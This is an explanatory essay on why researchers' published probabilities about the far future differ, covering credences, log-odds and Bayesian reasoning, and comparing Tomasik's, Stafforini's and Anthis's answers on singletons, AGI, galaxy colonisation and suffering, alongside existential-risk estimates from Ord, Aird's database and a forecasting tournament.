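# Why researchers publish different probabilities for the far future

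## Personal probabilities about the far future and how to compare them

People who study humanity's long-term future sometimes publish probabilities that one power will come to rule Earth, that humanity's descendants will settle the galaxy, and that the result will contain suffering on a vast scale. Their figures are close on some of these questions and differ by a factor of ten or more on others. Understanding these differences requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

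Philosophers call a person's own probability for a claim a *credence*. It runs from 0%, certainty that the claim is false, to 100%, certainty that it is true. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, treats "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence" as synonyms for it. A credence differs from the probabilities in an insurance table, which rest on counted cases. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, distinguish a frequentist, who takes a probability from the record of past events, from a Bayesian, who states a level of belief and should give reasons for it so that others can challenge it. Nobody has a record of past galactic settlements, so any probability given for one is a credence. Loewer (1998), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, reports that some critics deny that people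 have precise degrees of belief at all. If they are right, a published 5% may stand for a vague range around 5%.

The term *singleton* comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), where it means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces would qualify. Researchers care because a singleton could end arms races and other coordination failures, but a bad one would have no rival to overtake it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that one will eventually form, which is a credence above 50% with no deadline.

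Settlement of the galaxy matters because the Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars, and a civilisation that spread among them could contain far more lives than Earth ever will. It is also linked to whether a singleton forms. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which, without a singleton, settlers race one another and use up the resources they are competing for.

An *s-risk* is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth so far. People who give priority to preventing suffering worry that growth could multiply bad lives along with good ones. An *existential catastrophe*, by contrast, is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe with no vast suffering after it, while a civilisation that most people would consider a success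 might still contain suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

### Why nobody can score these numbers

Forecasters normally earn trust by scoring well on past predictions. The score is usually the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) over many questions. A forecast about the year 5000 can't be scored yet because nobody knows the outcome. Carl Sagan remarked that a theory about the end of the world can't be tested more than once, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

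A single outcome would reveal little about which forecast was better. Suppose one person puts 5% on an event, another puts 0.5%, and it does not happen. If the penalty is the squared error, theirs are 0.0025 and 0.000025. Both are much smaller than the 0.09 for a forecaster who gave a losing election candidate 30%. Because Earth has only one history, we can't observe the dozens of similar cases needed to tell a reliable 5% from a reliable 0.5%.

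So far, a good record on questions that resolve soon gives little reason to prefer one person's probability for 2100, let alone for the year 5000. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to establish how success at short-range prediction relates to success at long-range prediction. They add that superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-run questions, did markedly worse on events more than twelve months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, has since partly tested whether short-run accuracy can help in choosing between long-run forecasts. In 2022 it had 169 domain experts and superforecasters answer 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about catastrophe by 2100. Once 38 of the short-run questions had outcomes, the institute found correlations close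 to zero between accuracy on them and beliefs about the long-run risks, though those outcomes cover only a few years. Past long-range forecasts are not much help either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and found many forecasts too imprecise to judge.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. They would assign elite forecasters at random to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median judgment. The teams would get feedback within days, even about events decades away, and the scheme rewards careful thought as long as careful thought is the best guide to what other careful people will conclude. But it directly measures only agreement, so two teams that shared a mistake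 would score very well. Karger and colleagues recommend treating such measures warily, as imperfect proxies for accuracy.

So for the far future the only thing to work with is the numbers people state and the reasons they give.

### Odds and log-odds

Subtracting one credence from another badly understates the disagreement when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Two people who give 0.5% and 5% disagree more than two who give 50% and 70%, even though the first pair differ by only 4.5 percentage points and the second by 20.

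Odds bring this out. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p). A credence of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and 70% gives 7 to 3, so the odds differ by a factor of 2.3. A credence of 0.5% gives odds of 1 to 199, and 5% gives 1 to 19, a factor of about 10.5. Taking the natural logarithm turns these factors into distances:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

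| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |

The log-odds gap between 0.5% and 5% is 2.35, and the gap between 50% and 70% is 0.85. When both credences are small, the log-odds gap is close to the logarithm of their ratio, so it is fair to say that 0.5% and 5% differ by a factor of ten. Ratios are a poor summary when both credences are close to 100%, because 99% and 99.9% have a ratio close to 1 but imply a tenfold difference in the probability that the claim is false. Their log-odds differ by 2.3.

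Percentage points are still useful for one purpose, deciding how much to spend on a problem. Someone making that decision multiplies probability by stakes, so a move from 50% to 70% changes the answer more than a move from 0.5% to 5%. Log-odds measure how much evidence separates two people, which is what matters for explaining why they disagree.

### What a gap consists of

The connection with evidence comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence when new evidence arrives. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The theorem gives

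P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and the same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [ P(H) / P(not-H) ] × [ P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ]

The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and further pieces of evidence simply add further terms:

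posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

Here the *prior* is a person's credence before weighing the evidence in question, and the *posterior* is their credence afterwards. Where pieces of evidence overlap, the likelihood ratio for each must be conditional on the earlier ones, or the sum counts the same fact twice.

On the log-odds scale, a piece of evidence shifts the credence of everyone who assigns it the same likelihood ratio by the same amount. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a credence of 1% to 4.8% and a credence of 10% to 35.7%. The second increase is about seven times as large in percentage points, but both are 1.61 in log-odds.

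Now write the equation for two people and subtract:

gap in log-odds = gap in priors + gap in summed log likelihood ratios

The evidence term covers both cases where one person knows something the other does not and cases where both know it but weigh it differently. Suppose Ruth and Omar disagree about whether a singleton will ever form. Ruth starts at 20% and Omar at 10%. Both consider a trend that Bostrom cites in favour, the growth of social organisation from bands to city-states to nation states and international bodies. Ruth thinks the trend is three times as likely in a world heading for a singleton as in one that is not. Omar thinks states would have grown to roughly this size either way, so he gives it a ratio of 1.5. Ruth has also read about improved surveillance and lie detection, which Omar has not, and this doubles her odds. She ends at 60% and he at about 14%. Her odds are nine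 times his: a factor of 2.25 comes from their starting points, 2 from their different readings of the trend, and 2 from what only she has read.

A reader who sees only the final figures, 60% and 14%, can calculate the roughly ninefold difference in odds but not the three factors behind it. Readers need the estimators' reasoning to find those factors, and many estimators publish little of it.

The division between prior and evidence also depends partly on when we start counting evidence. Ruth's 20% presumably rests on things she learned earlier in life. If she and Omar started counting from an earlier date, some of the gap between their priors would become a gap in evidence, but the total gap would stay the same.

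Beard and colleagues observe that in most sciences the exact prior matters little because evidence keeps arriving, whereas for unprecedented catastrophes evidence is sparse and priors have a disproportionate influence. If two people weigh the same evidence alike, the gap between their priors never shrinks in log-odds, but plentiful evidence can push both probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that the gap stops mattering in practice. With a combined likelihood ratio of 100,000, priors of 1% and 10% become 99.90% and 99.99%. Evidence about the far future is rarely that strong, so differences in priors stay visible in the published numbers.

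These comparisons assume that both people mean the same claim. If Ruth counts a universally shared moral code as a singleton, as Bostrom does, and Omar counts only a world government, part of the difference between their credences comes from their definitions. They could give different credences even if they agreed about every possible future. The term "existential catastrophe" has the same problem. The three reviewers raised the concern that such terms can be both normative and non-normative in their reply to Seth Baum's critique, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. Whether anyone is alive is a question of fact, but whether humanity has lost most of what it could have achieved depends partly on what one thinks is worth achieving.

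### Where the numbers appear

The best-known figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He gives about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, and about a 1 in 2 chance that humanity avoids every such catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. Ord writes that readers should not take the figures as precise and that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

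In a review of methods, Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten ways of producing such claims on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness. Individual opinion, the method behind most personal credences, scored high on accessibility and "Very Low" on handling uncertainty. Of the sources they examined, 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Researchers can disagree even when they use an explicit model. The review cites two analyses of the risk that laboratory work on influenza could start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but produced probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

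Aird (2020) merged the review's material with estimates from books, interviews and blog posts in *Database of existential risk estimates*, and invited readers to add more. The entries below come from the May 2020 version of Aird's spreadsheet, with log-odds added. Besides Ord's estimates, they include those of the philosophers John Leslie and William MacAskill and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the median answer from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

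| Estimator | Claim | Credence | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation on Earth fails to survive the century | at least 50% | at least 0 |
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction within five centuries | at least 30% | at least −0.85 |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Human extinction before 2100 | 19% | −1.45 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | about 17% | −1.61 |
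| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe in the 21st century | 1% | −4.60 |

Ord's figure is 16 percentage points above MacAskill's and at least 33 below Rees's, but in log-odds it is almost twice as far from MacAskill's as from Rees's, if Rees's is taken as exactly 50%. These comparisons are shaky because hardly any two rows concern the same event. Leslie's 30% covers five centuries. Spread evenly, that is about 7% a century, which would put him below Ord. The survey's 19% is close to Ord's 17% but covers only extinction, while Ord's figure also includes futures where people survive with their prospects ruined. His probability of extinction alone may be a good deal lower than the survey's figure.

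Aird warns on the cover sheet that most estimates within a category "are not of exactly the same thing", and that it is often hard to tell what conditions an estimator had in mind. Beard and colleagues generally read the claims they review as assuming that people will keep working against the risks about as hard as they do now. Ord's figures allow for a stronger response, and he writes that they would have been substantially higher otherwise. The reviewers also differ on what counts as an estimate. Beard and colleagues list the extinction figure from the Stern Review on the economics of climate change among individual judgments, while Aird leaves it out because, he says, it was never meant as an estimate. He does include a figure from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, along with Christiano's comment, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

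Aird also warns that the estimates "are unlikely to be very independent", since many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Agreement among ten people who each reached 10% separately would be impressive, but if nine of them had read the tenth's estimate, it might be little better evidence than one person's opinion. Readers of the spreadsheet can't tell how independent the estimates were.

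Brian Tomasik, Pablo Stafforini and Jacy Reese Anthis have each published a list of their personal probabilities about the far future. Each list covers many questions, so a reader can compare an author's answers with one another and with other people's.

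## Three published lists side by side

Tomasik, who writes mainly about how to reduce suffering, published the first of the three lists. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he assigns probabilities to about three dozen short propositions, on subjects from free will to the fate of the galaxy. He took a few of them from the PhilPapers Surveys, which ask professional philosophers for their views on standard disputes. He gives no argument for many of the numbers, but thinks they are still worth publishing because a person's probability combines many facts, intuitions and rules of thumb, and may be more informative than any single argument.

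Stafforini, a friend of Tomasik's, answered the same propositions in 2015. He explains in *My beliefs* that he copied the table into a spreadsheet, deleted the column with Tomasik's answers and sorted the rows alphabetically. The sorting was a sensible precaution because Tomasik's table ran roughly from the most probable proposition to the least, so a row's position would have revealed much of Tomasik's answer. Stafforini filled in his own column before looking at Tomasik's. He was tempted to adjust some answers afterwards but changed none.

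People who see someone else's number first tend to stay near it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises this worry about the figures in *The Precipice*, but readers can mostly rule it out here. Tomasik answered first, and Stafforini had not seen his answers, so when one gives 72% and the other 70%, neither was influenced by the other's number. The two also answered identically worded questions at about the same time, unlike most of the estimators in Aird's database.

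Still, the blinding hid only the numbers. Stafforini thanks Tomasik for discussions and clearly knew his views well, so some of their agreement may come from years of talking and reading the same things. We also have only Stafforini's word that he followed the procedure, though he called it a fun exercise and had little reason to cheat.

### The answers in 2015 and since

The table gives thirteen of the propositions that concern the long-run future, ordered by how far apart the two men were in 2015. The gaps are in log-odds, so a gap of 0.7 means the odds differ by a factor of about two, and a gap of 2.3 means they differ by a factor of ten. Stafforini's later figures come from *My beliefs, updated*, published in November 2020, and Tomasik's are his latest.

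| Proposition | Tomasik 2015 | Stafforini 2015 | Gap 2015 | Tomasik latest | Stafforini 2020 | Later gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans will eventually build human-level AGI, barring major disruptions to civilisation | 90% | 90% | 0 | 80% | 85% | 0.35 |
| Humans will go extinct within millions of years from a cause other than AGI | 10% | 10% | 0 | 5% | 40% | 2.54 |
| A government will build the first human-level AGI, if humans build one | 62% | 60% | 0.08 | 62% | 35% | 1.11 |
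| A singleton will eventually control Earth | 72% | 70% | 0.10 | 72% | 60% | 0.54 |
| AGI takeoff will be soft | 70% | 55% | 0.65 | 70% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Wild-animal suffering will be a mainstream moral issue by 2100, if biological humans still exist | 15% | 8% | 0.71 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Humanity's AGI will follow a design very close to CEV, if humans build one | 5% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.35 |
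| Whole brain emulation will come before AGI built from scratch | 42% | 65% | 0.94 | 30% | 40% | 0.44 |
| A world government will develop before human-level AGI | 35% | 15% | 1.12 | 25%† | 10% | 1.10 |
| Earth-originating intelligence will colonise the entire galaxy | 50% | 10% | 2.20 | 50% | 15% | 1.73 |
| By 2100 most people will regard factory farming as a great evil of the past | 60% | 10%‡ | 2.60 | 60% | 70% | 0.44 |
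| Human-controlled AGI would result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI | 65% | 5% | 3.56 | 52%† | 5% | 3.02 |
| Colonisation of space will cause net suffering, if it happens | 71% | 1% | 5.49 | 72%† | 10% | 3.14 |

† Tomasik has since changed the wording. He now writes of a "full" world government and asks whether colonisation causes more suffering than it prevents. On human-controlled AGI, he no longer asks what he would conclude after another ten years of thought.
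‡ Stafforini misread the proposition in 2015.

*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system about as capable as a human across mental tasks. A *soft takeoff* is a gradual rise from that level to something far more capable. *Whole brain emulation* means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. *CEV*, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The galaxy row excludes anthropic arguments, which draw conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers at this time and place.

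Stafforini answered all but one of the 36 propositions on the full 2015 list (the exception was whether physics is fundamentally digital). He and Tomasik were within five percentage points of each other on twelve propositions, including five on which they gave identical answers. Their odds differed by a median factor of three. I would not make much of the exact matches, since two people who answer mostly in multiples of five will often give the same number.

 

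The odds differed by a factor of ten or more on seven propositions. Four are purely philosophical: free will, the objectivity of morals, the nature of time, and whether every possible world is real. The other three are in the last three rows of the table. One is about factory farming, and its gap came from the misreading. The other two are about suffering. On one of these, the effect of space colonisation, the odds differed by a factor of about 240, partly because the two men read "net suffering" differently.

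The 2015 list has six more propositions about suffering, such as whether climate change or faster technological innovation will cause more of it. Tomasik and Stafforini both answered between 40% and 60% on all six, so their gap on colonisation doesn't show that they agree about events and disagree about suffering. A very large gap in log-odds requires at least one confident answer. On colonisation, Stafforini gave the confident answer. His 1% is 4.60 in log-odds from an even chance, while Tomasik's 71% is only 0.90 away. Tomasik gives a similar figure in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, where he estimates a probability of about 70% that colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces.

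A third person's answers make the close matches look less convincing. Michael Dickens, who writes about prioritising among charitable causes, posted his own in the comments under Stafforini's list, and four of them cover questions in the table. He gave 40% for colonisation causing net suffering and 20% for colonisation of the galaxy, both between the other two men's figures. But he gave 50% for wild-animal suffering becoming a mainstream issue, where they had given 15% and 8%. For extinction from a cause other than AGI, he gave 75% and they both gave 10%, which makes his odds 27 times theirs. Dickens later said that he no longer entirely agreed with his answers.

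### Anthis's list

In *My Answers to the Big Questions*, Anthis (2021) credits Tomasik's and Stafforini's lists as part of his inspiration, so his numbers may not be independent of theirs. He last updated the list in March 2026. He words every belief so that his probability is at least 50%, so a reader sometimes has to reverse a proposition before comparing it. For example, he gives a 55% probability that wild-animal suffering will *not* be a mainstream issue by 2100, which is equivalent to 45% that it will be. Five of his propositions are close enough to the other lists for a rough comparison.

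| Proposition | Tomasik latest | Stafforini 2020 | Anthis 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is possible | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| A singleton will control Earth (Anthis: a single dominant superintelligence) | 72% | 60% | 75% |
| AGI takeoff will be soft (Anthis: slower than the midpoint of the debate in 2021) | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| At least ten years before AGI, debate about its risks will be as mainstream as global warming was in 2015 | 67% | 55% | 35% |
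| Wild-animal suffering will be a mainstream moral issue by 2100 | 15% | 15% | 45% |

In the second row, Anthis is answering a different question from the other two, so the similar figures don't show that all three agree. His 75% is the probability that a single superintelligence will have no equal for long enough to become more powerful than any one government. It could still be weaker than all the governments together, in which case it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A singleton also doesn't require superintelligence, since a world republic would be one. Someone could therefore consistently give 75% to Anthis's proposition and a much higher or lower figure to Tomasik's.

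The wild-animal row has a similar problem. Tomasik and Stafforini assume only that biological humans still exist in 2100, whereas Anthis assumes there has been neither AGI nor a population collapse. He thinks AGI is as likely as not by 2032, so he is describing a world he considers improbable, and the other two may have imagined a very different one.

Anthis has no entry for colonisation of the galaxy or for the suffering it might cause, the two subjects on which the other lists differ most interestingly. He gives a 75% probability that at least a thousand humans or human descendants will be alive in 2100. That implies a 25% probability of something close to extinction this century, but the figure covers any cause, including AGI, so it can't be compared with Tomasik's 5% or Stafforini's 40%.

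### Which gaps narrowed and which widened

Stafforini changed 30 of his 35 answers between 2015 and 2020. Over the years, Tomasik has removed two of those 35 propositions from his page and changed his answers to 20 of the remaining 33. By then each man could see the other's numbers, so the later answers, unlike the original ones, were not protected from the other's influence.

The gap narrowed on 15 of those 33 propositions, widened on 13 and stayed practically the same on 5. In the table, the two men moved closer on colonisation of the galaxy, the suffering it would cause, human-controlled AGI, soft takeoff, brain emulation and both animal questions. They moved apart on the singleton, extinction, CEV, whether a government will build the first AGI and, slightly, whether humans will build AGI at all. Both lowered their figures for world government, and the gap there hardly changed.

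The gaps may have narrowed because of random error in the estimates, rather than because the two men persuaded each other. Six of the seven gaps of a factor of ten or more shrank, while of the nine smallest gaps, six grew and three stayed the same. We would expect something like this if both men had guessed again with some random error each time, because a very large gap is more likely to shrink than grow, and a gap of zero can only grow. Stafforini also didn't move consistently towards Tomasik's 2015 answers. On the 26 propositions where they had disagreed and Stafforini later changed his answer, he moved closer to Tomasik's original figure on 16 and further from it on 10, which is not far from the even split expected by chance.

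The most striking change is on extinction. In 2015 both gave 10% for extinction from a cause other than AGI. Tomasik has since lowered his figure to 5% and Stafforini has raised his to 40%, so their odds now differ by a factor of nearly 13. Stafforini's new figure fits better with his other answers. In 2015 he said he doubted the galaxy would be colonised because extinction would quite likely come first, yet he gave only 10% to extinction from anything but AGI. Extinction caused by AGI might not prevent colonisation, because the AGI could colonise the galaxy itself and would count as Earth-originating intelligence.

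Stafforini gives no new reasons for the 2020 figures. He writes that his comments from 2015 still largely reflect his thinking, although his odds for colonisation causing net suffering had risen elevenfold. Apparently the same person can draw quite different numbers from much the same arguments at different times. Tomasik explains a few of his changes. He lowered his figure for brain emulation after learning more neuroscience, including work on mapping the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which convinced him that simple models of neurons leave out much of what happens inside them. He also cut his figure for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics from 70% to 40%, but a footnote still explains why he places "so much confidence" in it.

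These revisions give a rough standard for judging the gaps between people. Stafforini's odds on the median proposition changed by a factor of 1.9 in five years, while the median gap between him and Tomasik in 2015 was a factor of three. Some of his change was surely learning rather than noise. Even so, a gap of less than a factor of two between two people is no bigger than the change one of them might make to his own odds. The present gap on the singleton, 72% against 60%, is a factor of 1.7 in odds.

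Tomasik's figures changed less, by a factor of about 1.2 on the median proposition. That may mean his views are more settled, or only that he has not revisited some of the questions.

### Whether the resilient credences had changed less

In 2020 Stafforini added a rating of *resilience* to each answer. A credence is resilient if further thought or evidence is unlikely to change it. Most people's 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads is very resilient, but if they give 50% to an unfamiliar river being longer than the Rhine, checking an atlas would move that credence close to 0% or 100%. Stafforini defines resilience as the likelihood that his credences will change if he thinks more, but he must mean the likelihood that they won't, since he gives the rating "high" to the answers he is surest of.

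If the ratings reflect how stable his credences are, the ones he called resilient in 2020 should be those he had changed least since 2015. The table tests this on 33 propositions. It leaves out the factory-farming question, because he misread it the first time, and one question about aesthetics, because he moved from 99.9% to 100%, which has no finite log-odds.

| Resilience in 2020 | Propositions | Median change in percentage points | Median change in log-odds |
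| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highish | 8 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 16 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Lowish or low | 9 | 15 | 0.65 |

The ratings match the changes fairly well when those are measured in percentage points. None of the eight "highish" credences had moved by more than 9 points, while several of the others had moved by 20 or 30. But the groups hardly differ when the changes are measured in log-odds. All eight "highish" credences were at 10% or below or at 85% or above, while most of the "lowish" and "low" ones were between 30% and 70%. A given change in log-odds moves the percentage less near 0% or 100% than near the middle.

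Stafforini's ratings agree with his history if he meant change in percentage points, but not if he meant the strength of evidence it would take to move him. For example, he rated his answer on colonisation and net suffering "highish" after moving it from 1% to 10%, which is a small step in percentage points but one of the largest on the list in log-odds.

He could also see his old answers when he assigned the ratings, which weakens the test. He may have called a credence resilient because he had not changed it much. The ratings are predictions about his future opinions, so checking them would take a third set of answers.

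### Anthis's date for AGI

Anthis logs his revisions with dates and reasons, so readers can follow how his opinion about AGI changed. He defines AGI strictly, as a single system at least as smart as the average human on every measure, including physical movement. At the start of 2022, his median year for AGI was 2062, meaning he thought it was as likely as not to exist by then.

In April 2022 he moved it to 2055. The image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM were slightly more brittle than he had expected, but models trained to reason step by step were much better than expected at explaining their answers. He had also come to believe that people underestimate what neural networks can represent, and that AI alignment research would speed up AGI more than he had thought.

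In February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he moved his date to 2048 because of the money, attention and talent going into the field, and what looked like an arms race between Microsoft and Google. The technical news alone would have made his date slightly later.

Anthis made his largest revision, to 2036, in November 2024. He had expected enthusiasm for AI to fade by then, and he thought any "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, would be milder under a Trump presidency than under a Democratic one. He says he was deliberately "overdoing" this update because his earlier ones had all gone in the same direction. In March 2026 he moved the date to 2032 because there had been no large slowdown. He still considers current systems weaker than people with short timelines believe, but he now gives more weight to the resources being spent on the race to AGI.

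The reasoning behind the "overdone" update is sound. Someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, because a credence should already reflect what they expect to learn. His next revision still went the same way, which is weak evidence that he hadn't gone far enough, though he may just have been surprised again. The last revision moved his estimate by the fewest calendar years, but it was not the smallest as a proportion of the expected wait. In 2022 he cut that wait from about 40 years to 33, and in 2026 from about ten years to six.

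A change like this ought to affect other numbers on the list, and some did change. Anthis raised his probability for a single dominant superintelligence from 65% to 70% and then to 75%, citing his shorter timelines both times. He also gives a 35% probability that AGI risk will become as mainstream as global warming was in 2015 at least ten years before AGI arrives, but he records no change to that figure. If AGI arrives by 2032, the public debate had to reach that level by 2022, and it plausibly had not. Nearly all of the 35% must then come from cases where AGI arrives after 2032. He gives those cases half his probability, so he would have to think the
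debate has about a 70% chance of reaching that level in time in them. He may well believe that, but it seems at least as likely that he set the figure when his median was 2062 and has not revisited it.

### How precise the authors think they are

All three warn readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Tomasik says that a few of his probabilities come from careful thought but that most are "quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions". He uses numbers only because they are somewhat more specific than words like "probable", so his 62% and 67% don't imply that he could distinguish either figure from 65%. Anthis says he is not an expert on most of his topics.

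Stafforini doubted some of his 2015 answers as soon as he compared them with Tomasik's. For example, he had given 25% to the "Rare Earth" explanation of why we see no aliens (planets able to produce complex life are extremely uncommon), while Tomasik had given it 50%. Stafforini commented that he had very little confidence in his figure and that Tomasik's was probably closer to the truth. Yet five years later he had lowered his estimate to 10%, and Tomasik has since raised his to 67%.

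Another was modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours. Stafforini had given it 1% and Tomasik 40%. On reflection, Stafforini thought his 1% was overconfident and suggested 5–10% instead, but he left the 1% in the table. In 2020 he gave 20%. Tomasik's odds are 66 times Stafforini's original odds, but less than three times his 2020 odds.

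## Gaps that come from wording and response format

Stafforini suspected, when he compared his 2015 answers with Tomasik's, that a few of their disagreements were merely verbal, meaning that they used a word differently and might otherwise agree. This is at least partly true of their largest gap on the long-run future, which is about space colonisation.

### Net suffering

Tomasik gave a probability of 71% to the claim that space colonisation will cause net suffering if it happens, and Stafforini gave it 1%. Stafforini took "cause net suffering" to mean producing a future with more suffering than happiness. He thought this very unlikely because the agents shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness and would already have driven most other sentient species extinct. Tomasik's answer puzzled him, and he wondered whether Tomasik meant that there would be more suffering after colonisation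 than before it. Stafforini said he would give that claim 99%.

Tomasik uses "net suffering" in yet another sense. He explains in a note on his page that an action causes net suffering if it causes more suffering than it prevents. An action that causes one unit of suffering and prevents four therefore prevents three units of net suffering, regardless of its effect on happiness. He has since added this definition to the proposition, and his probability moved only from 71% to 72%, so he had probably meant it this way all along.

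| Statement | Tomasik | Stafforini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The colonised future will contain more suffering than happiness | no answer | 1% |
| There will be more suffering after colonisation than before it | no answer | 99% |
| Colonisation will cause more suffering than it prevents | 71%, now 72% | no answer |

No row has an answer from both men. The closest comparison is between Tomasik's 71% and Stafforini's 99%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 40 (3.70 in log-odds), down from about 240 (5.49). The gap also changes sign, because Stafforini is now more confident than Tomasik that colonisation will bring additional suffering.

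Even this comparison is not quite fair, because "more than before" compares two times in one history, while "more than it prevents" compares two possible histories. Suppose the part of space that humanity could reach now contains 10 units of suffering a year. If humans colonise it, that rises to 1,000, but if they stay at home, another civilisation or an AI outside human control colonises it and suffering rises to 5,000. Suffering after human colonisation would then be a hundred times what it was before, yet colonisation would have prevented a net 4,000 units a year. Anyone who takes such rivals seriously should be less confident of the third statement than of the second, so Stafforini might answer Tomasik's question with a probability well below 99%. Rivals may also be one reason Tomasik gives only 72%, even though he writes that filling the cosmos with sentient beings means, in expectation,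 creating astronomical amounts of suffering.

The same ambiguity can make people appear to agree when they don't. In 2015, both men gave 55% to the proposition that faster technological innovation increases net suffering in the far future. But Stafforini says in a comment that he expects the effective altruism movement to cause more suffering and even more happiness, and therefore to make net suffering less likely. If he read "net suffering" that way throughout, the two men gave the same probability to different claims.

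### A great evil or the great evil

Stafforini's answer on factory farming came from a simpler mistake. The proposition says that by 2100 most people will regard factory farming as *a* great evil of the past. He read it as *the* great evil, and gave 10% because there are so many other candidates, by ordinary moral standards, for the worst thing humans have ever done. He thought about 60% was right for Tomasik's actual wording, especially if meat grown without animals replaces factory farms.

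Tomasik's figure was also 60%, so the gap of 2.60 in log-odds disappears. Stafforini had seen Tomasik's answer when he wrote the correction, which may have helped make the match exact. But any change had to be upwards. Anyone who regards factory farming as the greatest evil of the past also regards it as a great evil, so the weaker claim can't be less probable than the stronger one.

### Events, deadlines and conditions

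If one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable. Two people who each estimate one of the claims can therefore give different numbers without disagreeing.

Human extinction implies the death of at least a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 and of a "catastrophe", defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that domain experts put extinction at 6% and catastrophe at 20%, while superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%. The superforecasters were less worried about both events, but a reader who compared their 9% for catastrophe with the experts' 6% for extinction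 would conclude that they were more worried. The size of the disagreement also depends on the event, since the two groups' odds differ by a factor of 6.3 on extinction and 2.5 on catastrophe.

Neither question is about existential catastrophe as Ord defines it. His definition also includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity's prospects are ruined, and it excludes any loss of life from which humanity would fully recover.

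A claim about one cause can look more probable than a claim about all causes if only the second has a deadline. Anthis gives a 25% probability that fewer than a thousand humans or human descendants will be alive in 2100, whatever the cause. Yet he gives 30% to AGI, only one possible cause, leading to the extinction of human society. The figures are compatible because the 30% has no deadline, and because human society might die out while more than a thousand people survived. In comments from 2015, Stafforini put extinction this century at about 20%, but his table gives only 10% to extinction over millions of years from causes other than AGI. Both can be right only if AGI accounts for at least 10 of the 20 percentage points.

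A conditional probability is harder to compare with an unconditional one because the reader also needs to know how probable the condition is. Anthis gives 50% to a fusion plant generating a net 100 megawatts by 2063, supposing that there is neither AGI nor a population collapse before then. He adds the condition to many of his forecasts so that they depend less on his date for AGI. In a footnote, he gives more than 90% to fusion being developed very quickly once superintelligence exists. Suppose he also gave 80% to superintelligence arriving in time, and ignored the chance of a collapse. His overall probability for the fusion plant would then be at least

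0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Someone who published an unconditional 82% would appear to disagree with his 50% but might agree with him about everything. Conditions also made a large difference in the tournament. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI, or AI with comparably large effects, would exist by 2070.

Estimates of risk also vary in whether they allow for people's efforts to reduce it. Ord's 1 in 6 allows for a growing response. He tentatively compares humanity to someone who was heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun but will probably remove one before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, this means his figure without the extra effort would be 1 in 3, or 2.5 times the odds. He could therefore have published either number without changing his mind about any danger.

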